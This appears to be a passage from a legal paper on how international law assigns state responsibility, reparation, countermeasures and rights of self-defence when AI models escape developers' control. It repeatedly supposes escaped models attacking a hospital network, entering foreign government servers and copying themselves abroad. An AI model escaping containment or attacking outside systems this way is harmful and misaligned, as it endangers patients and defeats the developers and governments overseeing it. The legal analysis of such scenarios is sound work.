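Suppose that in March 2027 an American developer is training an internal model with weak safeguards. The model gets into an Australian hospital network and shuts it down for two days. Nobody in the US government ordered this, so, like the Medicare breach, it is not an act of the United States. The harm is serious this time, so Australia has one less obstacle to holding the US responsible. More importantly, US officials can't say the same things about what they knew as they could after the Medicare breach.

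The US government has known since July 2026 that an internal model can escape and attack an outsider, and since September that one can enter a foreign government's servers. It also knows that two of the country's leading developers have had such incidents. Under Buchan's approach to foreseeability, accidents with similar systems make the next one foreseeable. After another escape, an American lawyer could no longer argue convincingly that a reasonable government would not have expected this kind of accident.

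OpenAI urges governments to require AI developers to secure the systems they control. It says its investigations of the Hugging Face attack and other misaligned behaviour show that the industry needs stronger standards. A government that did nothing after hearing this from the developer concerned could hardly claim to have relied on the company's assurances.

If a court required actual knowledge of a specific danger, knowledge of the general risk would not settle the case. The United States would say that it knew about other models but had heard nothing about this one. Australia would answer that the missing report was the US government's fault, since by 2027 it had every reason to require one. That argument was weak for June 2026, when even OpenAI did not know what had happened. It is much stronger if the developer's engineers saw the model probing outside networks in February and no law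 required them to report it.

What can fairly be expected of a state also depends on how long it has had to act. When Anthropic's agents attacked an outside organisation in August 2026, federal officials had known about the Hugging Face incident for a few weeks at most. No legislature could fairly have been expected to act that quickly, but an agency could have called the leading developers and asked how they were monitoring their internal models. A government that had done neither after eight months would have a much weaker excuse.

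The comparison with other countries could also come to count against the United States. Washington will find it harder to call its own approach normal if Australia's bill has become law by then and European authorities are receiving reports. If the bill has stalled and other countries have done nothing, the comparison will still favour the United States, even though every country has had the same warning.

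Australia would still have to prove that better regulation would have kept the hospital running. The Medicare breach would help, because it drew attention to a specific gap, the weaker safeguards on internal models. If the United States had left that gap open and investigators found that the ordinary safeguards would have blocked the model, the link between the failure and the damage would be fairly direct. If the United States had required those safeguards, and inspectors had checked them and found nothing wrong, it would probably not be responsible for the two days the hospital lost.

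## What an injured state may claim or do

Suppose State C proves that State A is responsible for what happened to C's hospitals. If the attack was A's own act, A is responsible for the attack and the damage it caused. If A only failed to prevent the attack, A is responsible for its inaction, and C can recover only the losses it can trace to that inaction. Bosnia received no money from Serbia because it could not prove that link.

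An injured state can still recover its whole loss on a claim for failure to prevent. The International Law Commission found that international practice does not support reducing what a state owes because somebody else also caused the damage, except where the victim was partly at fault. The ICJ ordered Albania to pay in full for damage from mines, even though Albania had not been shown to have laid them. The Commission thought the case for full payment was even clearer when the other cause was a private person. So if C can prove that a timely order from A would have stopped the system, A owes the whole loss, even though a private firm built the system and let it escape.

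### Ending the attack

A state that is committing a wrongful act must stop, which lawyers call *cessation*. This applies to omissions as well as acts. If A's army runs the system, A must end the attack itself and shut down every copy it can reach. If A's wrong was failing to supervise a private firm, A must start doing what it neglected to do. It could order the firm to revoke the system's access keys, ask State B to cut the power to the rented machines, and send C the information C's engineers need to find the remaining copies. A cannot justify withholding that information by citing its own laws protecting the firm's trade secrets.

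The International Law Commission noted that proportionality does not limit cessation, the duty to stop a wrongful act. A therefore could not leave its army's system running inside C's hospitals just because shutting it down would be expensive. This helps C less if A's wrongful act was failing to supervise a firm, because that duty requires only reasonable measures. Once A does all it reasonably can, it has stopped its own wrongful act, even if three copies of the system survive abroad and the attack continues.

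If the firm has already switched everything off, there may be nothing left to stop, but C can still ask for *assurances and guarantees of non-repetition*. An assurance is usually a verbal promise, while a guarantee involves preventive measures. Germany asked for both in the LaGrand case, after the United States admitted failing to notify German prisoners of their right to consular help. The ICJ accepted an American commitment to carry out specific measures as a sufficient general assurance, and let the United States choose how to meet its obligations in future cases.

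C could likewise ask A to require incident reports or containment tests, but a court would probably let A decide how to prevent another escape. The Trail Smelter tribunal gave much more detailed orders, but Canada and the United States had asked it to. Guarantees are also fairly exceptional. C's request would be stronger after a third escape from the same laboratory than after a first.

### Repairing the damage

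The standard for reparation comes from a 1928 judgment about a German-owned factory in Poland. The responsible state must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act" and restore the situation that would probably have existed without it. The duty arises without any demand from the injured state.

Reparation can be restitution, compensation or satisfaction. Restitution would mean returning stolen patient records, deleting the copies and handing over any keys needed to unlock encrypted files. Compensation would cover harm that A cannot undo, such as ruined machines, the cost of moving patients, and deaths or injuries caused by delayed treatment. Satisfaction is usually an apology or a formal acknowledgement of the breach. None of these is a punishment, so recklessness by A's officials would not entitle C to extra money.

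C does not need a financial loss to claim satisfaction. After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific island and then broke the agreement. An arbitral tribunal found that the breach had injured New Zealand's dignity and prestige, although it had cost the country no money. For an intrusion like the Medicare breach, satisfaction is probably the most a successful claimant could expect.

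C's own conduct can reduce the award. The International Law Commission expects even an innocent victim to act reasonably once the harm begins, and a state that fails to do so may lose compensation for damage it could have avoided. If A warned C on Monday which machines were at risk and C left them connected until Thursday, A would not have to pay for the damage the system did to those machines in between. A could also argue that C's hospitals contributed to the injury by ignoring a security update for years.

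### Proving that the breach caused the loss

C must show that A's breach caused the loss. Showing that the loss would not have happened without the breach is not enough. A tribunal may consider how direct or foreseeable the damage was, whether officials caused it deliberately, and whether the rule A broke was meant to prevent that kind of damage. The cost of repairing a hospital scanner would probably pass all of these tests, but a fall in C's stock market after the attack probably would not.

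The leading recent decision on causation is the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), about Uganda's military operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 1998 and 2003. The Court had held Uganda responsible in 2005. Congo then claimed more than $11 billion in compensation, and the Court awarded $325 million. It rejected Congo's largest claim, $5.7 billion for damage to the national economy, partly because Congo had not proved a sufficiently direct and certain link to Uganda's conduct.

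The Court treated the district of Ituri differently. Uganda had occupied it and so had a duty of vigilance to prevent abuses there, including by rebels acting on their own account. Because Uganda had failed in that duty, the Court required it to prove that a particular injury in Ituri was *not* caused by its failure. Uganda had relied on the Bosnian genocide judgment, which requires the claimant to show that proper action would have averted the harm, but the Court said the two situations were not comparable because Ituri was under occupation. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* observes that the Court based this change in the burden of proof on the nature of Uganda's obligation.

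C would want the same treatment, because A and the firm hold most of the evidence about what a timely order would have achieved. It could argue that a government controls its own territory at least as much as an occupying army controls foreign territory. A would cite Corfu Channel, where the Court said that control of territory does not shift the burden of proof. C could fairly reply that Corfu Channel concerned whether Albania had known of the mines, whereas the Ituri ruling concerned causation after the Court had already found a breach. But the Court tied the Ituri ruling so closely to occupation that C should prepare to prove causation itself.

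Outside Ituri, Uganda owed nothing for damage by rebel groups it did not control, because it had not breached any duty of vigilance there. Where Uganda had unlawfully supported a group, the International Court of Justice examined whether that support had caused each type of damage. Congo had also asked Uganda to pay for 45 per cent of all the damage in some categories, which was roughly Uganda's share of influence over Congolese territory. The Court found no basis for that figure in law or in fact. C would therefore be unwise to claim a percentage of its damage from A because A hosts that share of the world's AI industry.

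If A and B both broke their duties, C may not have to work out how much damage each caused. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) treats states as sharing responsibility when their wrongful acts contribute to a single injury that cannot be divided. In 2022 the Court accepted that one state may sometimes have to pay for all of the damage, but said that in other cases a court should divide responsibility for it. The damage to the hospitals looks more like a case for full payment, since A's failure to contain the system and B's failure to switch it off led to the same broken machines. But if B learned of the program only on the second day, A alone would be responsible for the first day's damage.

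### Negotiation, injured companies and the ICJ

Most such claims would be settled by negotiation, as Canada's was over Cosmos 954. The two governments can also agree to arbitrate, as Britain and the United States did over the *Alabama*. A might prefer to pay a fixed sum without admitting fault, to avoid a ruling that other countries could use.

C can claim directly for damage to its public hospitals. If a private company owns the damaged hospitals, C may take up the company's claim as its own, which lawyers call *diplomatic protection*, but the company has no right under general international law to make C do so. The company must normally have C's nationality, which usually depends on where it is incorporated, so a hospital chain registered in another country might have to ask that country's government for help.

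The company must also normally try A's courts first, so that A has a chance to put things right. That requirement makes sense for an investor who chose to do business in A, but less sense for a hospital in C that may never have heard of the firm. The Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection make an exception where the victim had no relevant connection with the responsible state. The exception was partly meant for cross-border pollution, and harm from an escaped AI system seems to fit it well.

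C can sue A at the ICJ only if A consents, and the United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, have not given general consent. The United States used to accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, under which states agree in advance to let others sue them. It gave notice of withdrawal in October 1985, after the Court decided that it could hear Nicaragua's case against the United States. China does not accept compulsory jurisdiction either. C could look for a treaty in which A agreed to send disputes to the Court, such as some older American commerce treaties. C would then have to show that the escape broke that treaty.

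Even with a judgment, C might not receive any money. In 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the Nicaragua judgment, and in 1991 Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation under a new government. C could instead ask the UN General Assembly to request a non-binding advisory opinion, which would not require A's consent.

### Countermeasures

With no court available, C may have to put pressure on A directly. It can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, known as *retorsion*, such as expelling diplomats or, if no trade agreement forbids it, banning the firm's products. C can do this without proving that A did anything wrong.

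A countermeasure goes further, because it would break C's own obligations to A if A had not acted unlawfully first. C might suspend a trade concession that it owes A under a treaty, or freeze A's government funds. Under the ILC Articles, it must meet several conditions:

- C must first call on A to stop or to make reparation. It must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights without that notice.
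- The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury. In 1997 the ICJ held that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when it diverted most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.
- C may not use or threaten force, violate fundamental human rights or breach the protection of diplomats.
- The aim must be to make A comply. C must therefore choose measures that it can reverse as far as possible, and end them once A has complied.

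A countermeasure also excuses C's conduct only towards the state that committed the wrong. Suppose C's technicians break into the data centre in B and delete the program. C could defend the break-in as a countermeasure against B if B had ignored C's calls to switch the program off, but if only A was at fault, the break-in would still violate B's rights.

The biggest risk is that C is wrong, because a state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken assessment is responsible for its conduct. C's investigators might trace the attack to B when the program had only routed its traffic through B's machines, or blame the firm in A for a copy that criminals had altered. If C had frozen A's money because of the second mistake, C would be the wrongdoer and would owe A reparation.

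C can also be wrong about the law. The United States has denied that states have a general duty of due diligence over computer networks. If a tribunal agreed, a countermeasure for breach of that duty would be unlawful even if C had traced the system correctly. C would do better to begin with retorsion and, where it can, rely on a duty that A accepts.

### Necessity

Sometimes neither A nor B has done anything wrong. A may have supervised the firm carefully, and B may be trying to find the program but lack the skill to remove it. C then has no right to take countermeasures. It could still plead *necessity*, which in rare cases excuses a state for breaking an obligation to a country that has not wronged it.

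Under Article 25 of the ILC Articles, C can plead necessity only if its act is the sole way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger, and does not seriously damage an essential interest of the state it affects. C cannot use the plea if it contributed to the situation. Hungary pleaded necessity in the dam case, citing the danger to its environment. The plea failed because Hungary had not shown that the danger was certain and imminent, and because it could have dealt with the danger in other ways.

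The Commission cites the *Torrey Canyon* as an example of a real emergency. The Liberian tanker ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters, and Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil after other methods had failed. Britain offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no other government protested.

A remote operation to delete the program in B could meet the conditions if patients were dying and B could not act in time. Germany and the Netherlands have said that necessity can justify operations in computer networks. But deleting the program would not be the only way to stop the harm if B could unplug the machines after one telephone call. The plea would also probably fail if the same machines ran B's own hospitals. Even if the plea succeeded, C might have to compensate the data centre's owner.

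### Why a failure to prevent harm does not permit force

Countermeasures may not involve force, and necessity is at best a doubtful basis for using it. To use force, C would have to rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The first question would be whether an escaped system can carry out an armed attack, which is disputed. Even if it can, the damage was grave enough, and C meets the other conditions of self-defence, C would still have to explain why it may use force on the territory of a state that did not attack it.

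In Nicaragua, the ICJ considered when a state's support for irregular fighters counts as an armed attack. The United States said that it was helping to defend El Salvador against Nicaragua, which it accused of sending weapons to rebels there. The Court accepted that a state can carry out an armed attack through irregular fighters. Under a General Assembly definition that the Court adopted, the state must send armed bands whose violence is as grave as an attack by regular forces, or have a "substantial involvement" in it. The Court held that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support was not an armed attack, though it might be an unlawful use of force or intervention.

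The British judge Sir Robert Jennings dissented, arguing that weapons combined with other kinds of help could amount to substantial involvement. Even on his view, the state must do something to help the attackers. The majority did not count arming rebels as an armed attack, even though a government that arms them has chosen to support their violence. A government that neglected to inspect an AI laboratory has done far less, so it has not attacked C, though it may owe C a great deal of money.

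Uganda made a similar argument in the 2005 phase of Armed Activities, saying it had sent troops into Congo to defend itself against rebels attacking it from Congolese territory. The Court rejected the defence because the rebels' attacks were not attributable to Congo. It also doubted that capturing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the Ugandan border was necessary to stop cross-border raids. It refused to treat the Congolese government's failure to act against rebels in a remote border region as toleration of them, since neither country had been able to control the area.

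The Court expressly left open whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces when no state is behind them. Judges Kooijmans and Simma thought the Court should have answered the question, and that self-defence was possible in such a case. Supporters of a wider right to use force rely on the fact that the Court left the question open.

Corfu Channel also gives C little support, because Albania's failure to warn of the mines did not entitle Britain to send in its navy to sweep them without Albania's permission.

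### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Some governments claim that a victim state may use force against a non-state group in another country, without that country's consent, if the other country's government is unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. They developed the argument mainly to justify strikes on terrorist groups. Deeks wrote in *Who Is on Board with "Unwilling or Unable"?* that a growing number of states supported it.

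Mexico invited governments to state their views on self-defense against non-state actors at an informal Security Council meeting in February 2021. Just Security's *Self-Defense Against Non-State Actors* (2021) lists Australia, Azerbaijan, Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, the Netherlands, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States as asserting a broad right to use force against such actors, though they did not all use the same test. The table applies some of these positions to State B, assuming that B wants to shut the system down but cannot.

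| Government | Position in 2021 | Could C strike the data centre in B? |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, China, Mexico, Sri Lanka | The territorial state must consent | No |
| Austria | Force may be lawful where state authority is completely absent | Not if B has a functioning government |
| India | Apparently requires repeated attacks, an unwilling host and active support from that host | Probably not |
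| Russia | A host that is fighting the group and cooperating must be asked for consent | Not without asking; unclear if B refuses |
| Australia, Netherlands | The host is unwilling or unable to stop an actual or imminent attack | Yes, while an attack is under way or imminent |
| United States | The host is unwilling or unable to confront the threat effectively | Yes, possibly even after the attack has ended |

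The American position is the broadest. Just Security notes that the United States treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack, and does not require a new attack to be imminent once the first has happened. Because so many of the leading developers are American, other states could use this position against the United States. If an American system were attacking a country's hospitals, that country could cite the American argument to justify using force in response. But bombing the developer's offices would not stop copies running elsewhere, so such a strike would be hard to call necessary.

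Opponents say that these claims have not changed the law. Brunnée and Toope argue in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors* that the doctrine, supported mainly by Western states, lacks the consistent and widespread backing that a customary rule needs. Mexico (2025) counted at least 78 times that states had invoked Article 51 since 2021, and denied that other states' silence meant they agreed. States often do not learn of the reports that others send to the Security Council to justify using force, and the Council did not discuss ten of those reports in 2020.

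Mexico's point about silence seems right, since a government cannot accept a legal claim it has never seen. The governments that did speak at the Security Council meeting also clearly disagreed. C therefore could not safely assume the doctrine is law, although some of its allies might defend it.

The doctrine's content is also uncertain. *Unwilling or Unable* observes that states and scholars had said almost nothing about what the test requires. Inability is harder to establish for B, which may simply not know which of ten thousand machines to disconnect, than for a government that cannot defeat an army of insurgents in its mountains. If C could solve B's problem by sending it a list of addresses or lending it two engineers, B would be able to stop the system with help, and C should have to offer that help before claiming that B is unable.

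In *Disentangling the Unwilling or Unable Standard for Foreign Intervention*, Ohlin (2022) argues that no single theory justifies both halves of the "unwilling or unable" test. In the hospital case, if B refuses to switch the system off, it has probably broken a duty to C, and C can at least say that B brought the consequences on itself. But if B has tried everything and failed, it has met its duty of due diligence and owes C nothing. The test would still let C bomb a country that had done all the law required, which is a good reason to reject the doctrine for hosts that are willing but unable.

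With a government like that, C's better option is to ask for consent. If B agrees, C's engineers can enter the data centre and disconnect the machines without violating B's sovereignty or using force against it.
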